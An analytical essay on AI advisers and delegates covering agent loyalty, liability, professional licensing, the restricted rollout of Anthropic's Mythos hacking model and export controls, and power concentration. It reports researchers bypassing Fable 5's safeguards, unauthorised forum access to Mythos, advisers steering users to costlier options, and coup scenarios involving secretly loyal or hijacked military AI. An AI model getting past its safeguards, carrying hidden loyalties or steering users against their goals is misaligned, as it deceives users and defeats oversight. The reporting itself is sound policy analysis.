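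Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty and that a company selling advocates could later give in to the same profit motive as the platforms. The Cisco and Carnegie Mellon results suggest that the first problem is serious. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B are open-weight models that can be run without a platform, yet their gaps on flights were $138 and $141. Users who control the software avoid a platform's reasons to steer them, but they are still exposed to whatever the model learned in training.

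### Could the law require loyalty?

Lawyers and many financial advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before their own and to avoid or disclose conflicts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI agents could carry digital credentials certifying that they owe their users such a duty.

A rule against conflicts of interest would cover commissions and hidden advertising. It probably wouldn't cover Gemini's $336 flights, because nobody in the experiment earned anything from the more expensive tickets. To cover them, the rule would also have to require the adviser to follow the user's stated goal or disclose when it doesn't.

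Somebody also has to be liable for the advice, but one company may train the model, another build the adviser and a third supply the list of products. The simplest rule would make the company that offers the advice liable to the user and leave it to recover any compensation from its suppliers. There are precedents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. In 2025 the English solicitors' regulator approved Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts, and held named solicitors accountable for what the system produces. But a person who downloads a model and runs it at home may have nobody to sue. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose would identify a responsible person or company, but for a home-made advocate that could be the user.

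A single user would find it difficult to detect a disloyal adviser, but an auditor can do so fairly cheaply. Suppose an adviser should be indifferent between two hotels, but 55% of the time it picks the one that pays it a commission. A traveller's ten requests would be too few to reveal the bias, but an auditor who made about 800 would have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. At 44 cents a request, the cost of the earlier lease review, the audit would cost about $350. Requests for the cheapest option make the best tests because they have a right answer. It is harder to imitate years of a real user's chats and emails, and to repeat the audit whenever the developer changes the model.

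Users can also protect themselves a little. They can ask the same question in a new session without personal data and compare the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the loyal adviser. OpenAI's advertising so far brings in $1 billion a year, or less than $1 for each of its more than a billion weekly users. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* reports that the company told investors to expect $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, or about $100 for each of today's users. Replacing that with subscriptions would exclude many people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point after Anthropic mocked chatbot ads, replying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", as quoted in Los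 Angeles Times' *Super Bowl spots spark fight over whether we're ready for ads* (2026). Free users of ChatGPT can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. People with little money therefore have to choose between more advice and advice without ads, while those on the more expensive plans get both.

### Who may give advice

Professional licensing already restricts who can give some kinds of advice, and the limits differ by field and country. American states generally let only licensed lawyers apply the law to a particular person's case. In England anyone can give most legal advice, but only authorised people can do certain work, such as conducting a lawsuit. American law treats some medical software as a device that needs regulatory clearance. It exempts certain tools for doctors who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation, but that exemption does not cover tools that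 advise patients. General chatbots largely avoid the device rules because their makers do not sell them for diagnosis.

Therapy has some of the strictest limits on AI advice. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can use AI for paperwork but cannot let it treat clients. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy remains legal, which leaves much room to dispute which chatbots the ban covers.

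Defenders of licensing point out that legal and medical advice are credence goods, meaning that buyers struggle to judge their quality even after receiving them. A tenant who misses a deadline on a chatbot's advice may learn of the mistake only after losing the flat, whereas a lawyer has insurance and can be struck off. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay gives them some support. The company, which settled for $193,000, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the commission, never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. However, the commission used ordinary consumer law, so the case also shows a government can punish false claims without reserving the work for lawyers.

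Critics reply that the professions often write the rules that keep competitors out. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, could face antitrust claims for driving non-dentists out of teeth whitening. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a program for drafting wills and leases amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. The state legislature exempted such software within months, provided it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

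Which side is right depends on what people would do without the AI. Someone who can afford a lawyer may be worse off with a chatbot, but many people with a debt or an eviction notice would otherwise have no advice. The evidence so far, from American courts and the hospital in Sichuan, is limited and favours neither side. A licence does not guarantee that a human adviser will put clients first either, as overprescription in Chinese hospitals suggests.

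The case for a licence seems weakest where the user or someone else can check the advice before it does damage, as with a letter disputing a double charge on a hospital bill. It is much stronger for someone in a mental health crisis, who may be unable to judge the advice and may suffer irreversible harm if it is wrong.

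## What do states gain or lose when the strongest advisers are restricted?

A state with early access to the best AI for finding software flaws gains a few months to repair its systems before attackers have anything similar. A state without access has to wait for other people's repairs, and may have to bargain with both a foreign company and that company's government. The main case so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got access five months after the first American companies. By about then, anyone could download a Chinese model with abilities similar to the original Mythos's.

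### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read a bank's customer records. Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so whoever gets the better tool first can repair or attack first. Mythos, a general model, works as an adviser when it reports a flaw and suggests a repair, and as a delegate when it carries out an attack by itself.

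Suppose a program crashes whenever it receives a file name longer than 255 characters. Noticing the crash is fairly easy, but working out which characters would make the computer run an attacker's commands is much harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concludes that the first version, Mythos Preview, was a major advance in this harder skill.

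Mythos's lead in finding flaws is less certain. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and judged it better at cyberattacks than earlier models. It solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, and in three of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that no earlier model had completed. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a real company might be harder to break into.

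One argument for restriction is that losing access to the strongest models may hurt defenders less than attackers, because a defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. But a defender with thousands of reported flaws also needs to know which to fix first, and a working exploit is the clearest evidence that a flaw is urgent.

### From 50 organisations to 15 countries

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds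 necessary to me* (2026), that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare.

All 11 named partners were American. Two weeks after the announcement, Britain was the only other country with access to Mythos, through its AI Security Institute. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes how governments reacted. The European Central Bank questioned banks about their defences. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic's staff in San Francisco but did not get the model. Many Chinese banks and energy companies ran software in which Mythos had found flaws, but they had no prospect of access.

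Companies complained too. Indian payment firms asked to test their own systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". JPMorganChase could check its software with Mythos while its German competitors could not, a difference that might reasonably matter to a customer choosing a bank.

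At first Anthropic chose the members itself. In late April the White House opposed its plan to admit about 70 more organisations, Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A state without access could not easily tell whether the Americans were excluding it for safety or to save capacity for themselves.

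Diplomacy may also have mattered. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* mentions reports that three Japanese banks got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing is weak evidence that the meeting led to the access, but it gave other governments a reason to raise the subject with Washington.

Despite the vetting, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restrictions, Lowenkron and Anderson report.

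On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Business Today, citing the Financial Times, reports that the countries include France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, and that NATO is among the new members.

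### The directive of 12 June

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI models with strong hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before any other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The framework could not serve as a basis for mandatory licensing.

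A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, for selected partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

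The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few firms had probably come to depend on it. The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a model that companies had used for a year.

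Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

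Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model could write the same exploit code, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Chinese intelligence already had a Chinese model that could do the work in Amazon's report, so the directive did not keep those capabilities from it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter in its support.

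Administration officials disagreed, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They also had some reason to worry about more than the flaws in the report, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that someone would probably find a broad way around such safeguards eventually.

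Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the directive surprised lawyers. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

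On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement left all users somewhat worse off. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to test them. DW reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

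In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary framework, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026). After the events of June, developers are unlikely to treat the framework as optional.

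### How Europe got access

The EU has some of the world's most detailed rules for AI developers, but in spring 2026 it could not test the model that worried it most. Its AI Office had met Anthropic regularly since August 2025 under a code of practice the company had signed, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, an article on a telecoms trade site. The article adds that Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission to seek permission from the US government.

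Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to an advanced AI security model after European officials flew to San Francisco in late May. News reports listed ENISA among the organisations that joined in June. But the EU had to set up a secure way to use the model before ENISA could start, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

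*Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that the two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Any government that wants an AI adviser to find weaknesses in its software has to show the adviser that software, and the company that runs the adviser may then hold a list of those weaknesses. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse.

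The American directive complicated the talks further. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Nor did Britain's AI Security Institute, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, although it had been among the first to test the original.

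European law gave the EU little leverage here. A regulator can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but they matter little to a developer that is not trying to sell the model there. Competition seems to have helped more. While Anthropic was still holding back, OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5. But both developers are American, so a US directive covering both would have left the EU with neither model. The French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a security model with European banks, and that model would avoid this risk if it were good enough.

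### Vetted access in November

Anthropic later replaced much of this case-by-case selection with applications. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a verification programme that opened in October with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing's members moved into one of the three. In November the company added Mythos 5.2 on the same terms.

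The price of Mythos also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40, the same as for the public Fable 5.2, so price no longer determines who has Mythos.

A scanning service may reduce the need to choose who gets the model. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 search their code for flaws and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Customers get the advice without unrestricted use of the model. This could work for a foreign ministry or a small bank as well as for a large American company. The provider would still have to check that customers own the code they submit, since an attacker could submit a copy of someone else's. The provider would also see the code, which was one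 of the EU's worries.

### How long does a head start last?

In April, Anthropic expected similar models to spread within about 18 months. In June, it expected many other developers to have them within 6 to 12 months. The first comparable open-weight model appeared after about five months, slightly faster than the usual lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

A reasonable estimate of the first partners' head start is therefore five to seven months. Organisations that joined in June had only about three months before the open-weight model appeared. Foreign ones may have had less, because their access to Mythos 5 remained uncertain after the directive. ENISA had no head start over attackers in access to models as capable as the original Mythos, though Mythos 5 was stronger.

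The value of this head start to a defender depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose the new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and the programs' maintainers can repair 120 a month. They will have repaired 360 after three months and 600 after five. If they could repair 200 a month, they would finish all 1,000 in five months. Faster repairs can protect as much as a longer head start, without restricting anyone's access to the model.

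Anthropic agrees that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. But its first commitments, in April, were mostly credits for using its model, worth up to $100 million, alongside $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In August it added $35 million in credits specifically for open-source security.

Each new version also gives those who get it first another head start. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. If the same rates held for 1,000 unknown flaws in an agency's software, the newer model would find 113 more. An agency that always gets the previous version would keep missing some flaws that users of the newer one could find.

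### Does vetted access protect those left out?

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a differential access programme, which means that defenders get a dangerous ability before attackers do. The argument for this is strongest for shared software. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and releases a fix, a hospital in Kenya and a bank in Shanghai that have never used Mythos are safer too, so the advantage is productive rather than positional.

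The argument is much weaker for software that only one organisation uses, since nobody in Glasswing will repair a German bank's own payment system. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU in late April to demand access to the model, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems realistically against an attacker who had it.

Repairs can also endanger people who install them late, because attackers can learn from the published repair, as in the Firefox case described earlier. A large bank may install an urgent update within hours, while a small hospital with one technician may take weeks. The head start helps that hospital only if it also gets help with updating. Trump's June order asks American agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, but hospitals abroad have no such promise.

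Outsiders also have to trust insiders to report the flaws they find. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, had access to Mythos. Trump's June order gave it a role in a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing flaws. A foreign government cannot check whether the agency passes on every flaw or keeps a few for its own use. This concern is older than AI, but a tool that finds thousands of flaws makes it more serious.

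Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told the New York Times it was a concern that one company could restrict access "using criteria that are opaque and unappealable". Lutnick's approved list did not resolve this concern, because he could change it whenever he liked. Published criteria would be an improvement even if the same organisations got access, because those refused would know what to change.

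Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have treated states equally, but it would have given attackers the same five months as defenders. This would probably have hurt the outsiders too, because defenders have to repair every important flaw and an attacker needs only one left unrepaired. A short restriction seems justified on this evidence. A wait of several months is harder to justify for an agency such as ENISA, whose job is defence and which had little time left to benefit when it got access.

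### A state that fears its own supplier

The United States could not take Anthropic's help for granted, even though the company is based there. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that the label barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Other agencies later sought exceptions so they could use Anthropic's Mythos.

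The Pentagon understandably fears that a developer could forbid a certain use of its model, or change the model with an update, while a commander is relying on it in a conflict. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes a federal appeals court's decision on 25 September to uphold the supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The paper also notes that in August a court in California had ruled that a parallel label under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

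If the risk is that the developer controls the model, most other suppliers of closed models pose it too, including those that currently agree with the Pentagon about acceptable uses, because a company's views or owners can change. An open-weight model on the military's own computers would remove that risk, but it would be about half a year behind in cybersecurity. A state can therefore use the best adviser, which somebody else controls, or a weaker one that it controls itself. It can also use both, keeping the weaker model ready for work that must not stop.

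Foreign governments face a harder version of this choice because they depend on both the American developer and the American government, which can overrule the developer. In June, Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers but could not.

### China's draft export controls

States without access to Mythos could turn to Chinese open-weight models, so China's own rules matter to them. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's directive, by contrast, treated remote use as an export.

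If a foreign power station runs a Chinese model on its own computers, China cannot switch the model off later, so it can refuse access only before the export. But if the station uses the model over the internet, the model's operator in China can cut off access at any time. Requiring a licence only for models that run on foreign users' own computers would therefore leave China with considerable influence over those who use its models online, whether or not that is the purpose.

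The draft also has large exceptions. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

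If the final rules keep these exceptions, open-weight models will probably continue to limit how long any American head start lasts. If China began to hold back its best models, excluded states and attackers would both wait longer for comparable ones, because American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones.

### Who may know that a code is weak?

In late 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The dispute that followed is more about knowledge than access to a model. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026).

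Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. When they published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December, they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

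A weakness in cryptography is harder to handle than a flaw in one program. Microsoft can repair Windows without telling anyone about the flaw until the update is ready. When a method of encryption is weak, thousands of companies and governments have to replace it in their own products, and they need a reason to spend the money. The details that persuade them may also show attackers where to look. A state that knows the weakness might also be able to read messages it has already intercepted and stored, and replacing the encryption later would not protect those messages.

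American officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptographic methods without publishing the discoveries, while saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries concern cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Other governments can follow the advice to switch, but they cannot judge for themselves which systems to replace first unless someone shares the details.

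The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The history of Mythos supports her. If a model elsewhere can find the same weakness about half a year later, a pause at two American companies would give defenders little extra time and could leave them knowing less than whoever finds the weakness next.

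## Would an adviser for every person keep power from concentrating?

An AI adviser for every person would help ordinary people organise and bargain, but it probably would not be enough to keep power from concentrating. Companies and governments would have advisers too, and even excellent advice gives people little power over someone who needs nothing from them. The outcome also depends heavily on whether a small group has far better AI than everyone else.

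### What personal delegates could do

Suppose a bar could earn an extra $3,000 by holding concerts on Friday nights for one summer. The noise would bother 200 households, which would accept an average of $10 each to put up with it, or $2,000 in total. The bar could compensate them and still make a profit. But if each household has to spend an hour on meetings and haggling, and values that hour at $20, reaching the deal costs $4,000. So nobody tries, and the town council either bans the concerts or lets the bar hold them without paying the residents.

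Transaction costs are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discussed a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the noise would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the question was which harm was worse. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the outcome would be the same whichever side the law favoured. The concerts would go ahead either way, and the law would decide only whether the residents were paid. Residents with a right to quiet would accept payment for the concerts, while those without that right would not pay the $3,000 needed to stop them.

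In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects personal AI delegates to make such deals cheap. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. Like Drexler, he expects many specialised systems rather than one all-powerful AI. Each delegate would act on its user's preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If delegates settled the bar's deal for 50 cents a household, negotiating it would cost $100 and leave $900 to share. Advisers would help less, because people would still have to make the decisions. If advisers cut each household's hour to ten minutes, negotiating the deal would cost about $667.

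The idea is most promising for large groups in which each person has little at stake. Suppose a factory's extra fumes would cost each of 10,000 residents $30 a year. Nobody would hire a $50,000 legal team over $30, so the factory can ignore them, although their combined loss is $300,000. If their delegates can find each other and form a coalition within seconds, the residents can split the legal fee and pay $5 each. Coalitions like this could also help the customers in the earlier example who each lost $2.50 to a company with a better negotiator.

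The idea has some official support. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, that envisages AI agents as people's "faithful representatives".

### When cheap bargaining still fails

Even when two users each have an agent, the agents can miss a deal that both users want. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two.

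Large groups have a deeper problem. Suppose the residents have a right to quiet and every household must agree to the concerts. The noise costs some households almost nothing and others as much as $20, with the rest spread evenly in between, and each household knows only its own figure. The bar can afford to pay each household at most $15, which any one household has a 75% chance of accepting. The chance that everyone accepts is 56% with two households, under 6% with ten and practically zero with 200. The bar could instead pay each household what the noise costs it, about $2,000 in total for 200 households, but then every household has a reason to exaggerate, and a loyal delegate would do so on its user's behalf.

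Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree, and each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others', the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls toward zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows the project is worthwhile. Faster negotiation does not help, because people still have a reason to hide how much they would gain or lose.

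Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. A homeowner who exaggerates then risks losing the deal without getting a bigger payment. But the bar may still be unable to afford a price high enough for the most sensitive household.

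Krier would also charge people who keep naming extreme prices, and make a group that blocks a project compensate those who would have gained from it. These rules weaken the right to refuse, so somebody needs the authority to impose them. The residents could also vote on the $15 offer. It would almost certainly pass, and the quarter of households that lose more than $15 would have to accept it.

Some agreements fail because each party gains by breaking them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce what customers can spend. Suppose there are ten such firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 a year but removes $30,000 of spending from the market, or $3,000 for each firm. The firm that replaces the worker gains $7,000, and the other nine lose $27,000 between them. All ten would be better off if none did it, but each would profit by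 breaking a promise to hold back, and its rivals could not easily check whether it had kept its word. The paper therefore argues for a tax on automation, which a government could enforce using payroll records.

Some transaction costs are useful. A reader commented under Krier's essay that overcoming them can reveal what people really want. A council that receives 200 letters about a bar knows that 200 people cared enough to write. If AI delegates write the letters automatically, the council learns much less from them, just as employers on Freelancer.com learned less from proposals once AI began writing them.

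### Companies and states would have advisers too

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy and in institutions. It recommends developing AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, but only as one of several measures. These delegates might not be enough, mainly because companies and states would have AI representatives too.

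Suppose, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the influence over what happens in a society, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI doubles everyone's influence, the shares stay the same. The individuals' share falls if AI multiplies the influence of companies and states by more than it multiplies theirs. For example, if AI doubles the influence of individuals and quadruples that of companies and states, the individuals' share falls to 43% (120 out of 280). Individuals lose their majority if the multiplier for companies and states is at least 1.5 times their own.

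Influence does not add up like this, since a weaker side can win outright in court or in an election. But the arithmetic shows that anyone raising the objection has to explain why companies and states would gain more.

Giving every person an adviser might not keep power from concentrating, because companies can spend more on theirs. Today, a person who sues a company faces human opponents. With AI, the company could spend a thousand times as much on computing for the case as the person can. How much this would help the company is uncertain, because in some tasks a better model adds little once both sides have a good enough one. Individuals may also gain more from their first competent legal adviser than a company with 50 lawyers gains from another.

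Companies may also find it easier to make their AI systems work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one delegate acting for a whole group of users with a separate delegate for each user. In one simulation, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 delegate achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate Opus 5 delegates that could message each other achieved 30%. Many delegates in the larger groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of delegates that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16.

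In another simulation, delegates arranged shared meals and trips. The single delegate honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate delegates did. The separate delegates nearly always sent the request to the delegate that placed the order, but it often arrived too late.

Simple changes fixed many of these failures. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead delegate and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single delegate. A company can appoint a lead for all its systems, but 10,000 strangers would first have to agree on one. None of the simulations included a market like Krier's, where delegates pay each other for concessions, so prices might still solve some problems that messages did not.

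### The same advice is worth more to people with capital

Equal advice can also widen the gap between individuals. Suppose two people use the same adviser and both start to earn 6% a year on their savings instead of 4%. The one with $10,000 gains an extra $200 in the first year, and the one with $10 million gains an extra $200,000. If both reinvest everything, the richer person still has 1,000 times as much as the poorer one, but an extra $200,000 a year is enough to pay for a lobbyist.

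Relative wealth changes too if the best strategies, such as buying and reorganising a whole company, require a lot of money. If the richer person earns 6% a year and the poorer one stays at 4%, the richer one has about 1,770 times as much after 30 years.

Advice could also narrow the gap, because rich people have long had good financial advisers. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2's advice led nearly everyone to own stocks. But this helps only people with money to invest. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that automation could shift income from workers to owners of capital. People who live on wages might then have less to invest each year, however good the advice.

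Wealth matters in bargaining as well. Krier concedes that a poor farmer in need of cash may sell a factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory's output is worth. He would therefore settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote. Whoever decides which questions go to a vote rather than to the highest bidder would have considerable power.

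### When only a few people have the best AI

Until now, enormous projects have needed many people, who could refuse to help. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader with millions of capable AI workers would need far fewer people to cooperate. If nobody else had comparable systems, a small group might be able to take over a government.

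80,000 Hours describes several ways a coup could happen when an army relies on AI. Officials could have the army's AI systems trained to obey them rather than the law. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that outsiders with weaker models fail to detect. A group with much better hacking tools could take control of the systems or disable them. A citizen's adviser could do little about any of these once a coup had begun.

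Personal advisers might even help the people who are taking power. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, citizens ask their advisers about a merger between the two leading AI companies. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the same companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Even millions of advisers do not provide independent opinions if they all run on a model whose maker has a stake in the answer.

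Advice helps people use their bargaining power but does not create it. In the earlier example, the seller of the Camry could refuse low offers because a dealer would pay $18,000. Workers can refuse to work, and governments depend on their taxes, which gives rulers a selfish reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, AI delegates for ten million workers could still organise a strike in seconds, but employers and governments would not need to settle it.

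Krier acknowledges that no outside court can hold a ruler to a bargain. He hopes that public records of negotiations and automated audits would make abuses riskier. They probably would, as long as courts and voters could still act on what the audits found.

An extreme concentration of power is far from certain. Open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, and 80,000 Hours accepts that using AI for AI research may not let the leader extend its lead. It adds that people who already have power will fight to keep it, and that anyone trying to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

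### Who in government may consult the best adviser?

Power can also shift within a government without a coup. In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, Tyler Cowen imagined an AI that could beat humans at evaluating policies, planning election campaigns, managing foreign affairs and writing court opinions. He asked who would be allowed to use it if it were too expensive or dangerous for everyone to have.

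Cowen asked, without answering, who would have access to the AI adviser. Could any member of Congress consult it, and would that help incumbents against challengers? Could the president deny it to others, including a rival candidate? Would the central bank's staff have access, or only its chair? If Britain guaranteed access to the opposition, could someone found a small party just to get it? These questions became less hypothetical in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary decided which organisations could use Mythos 5.

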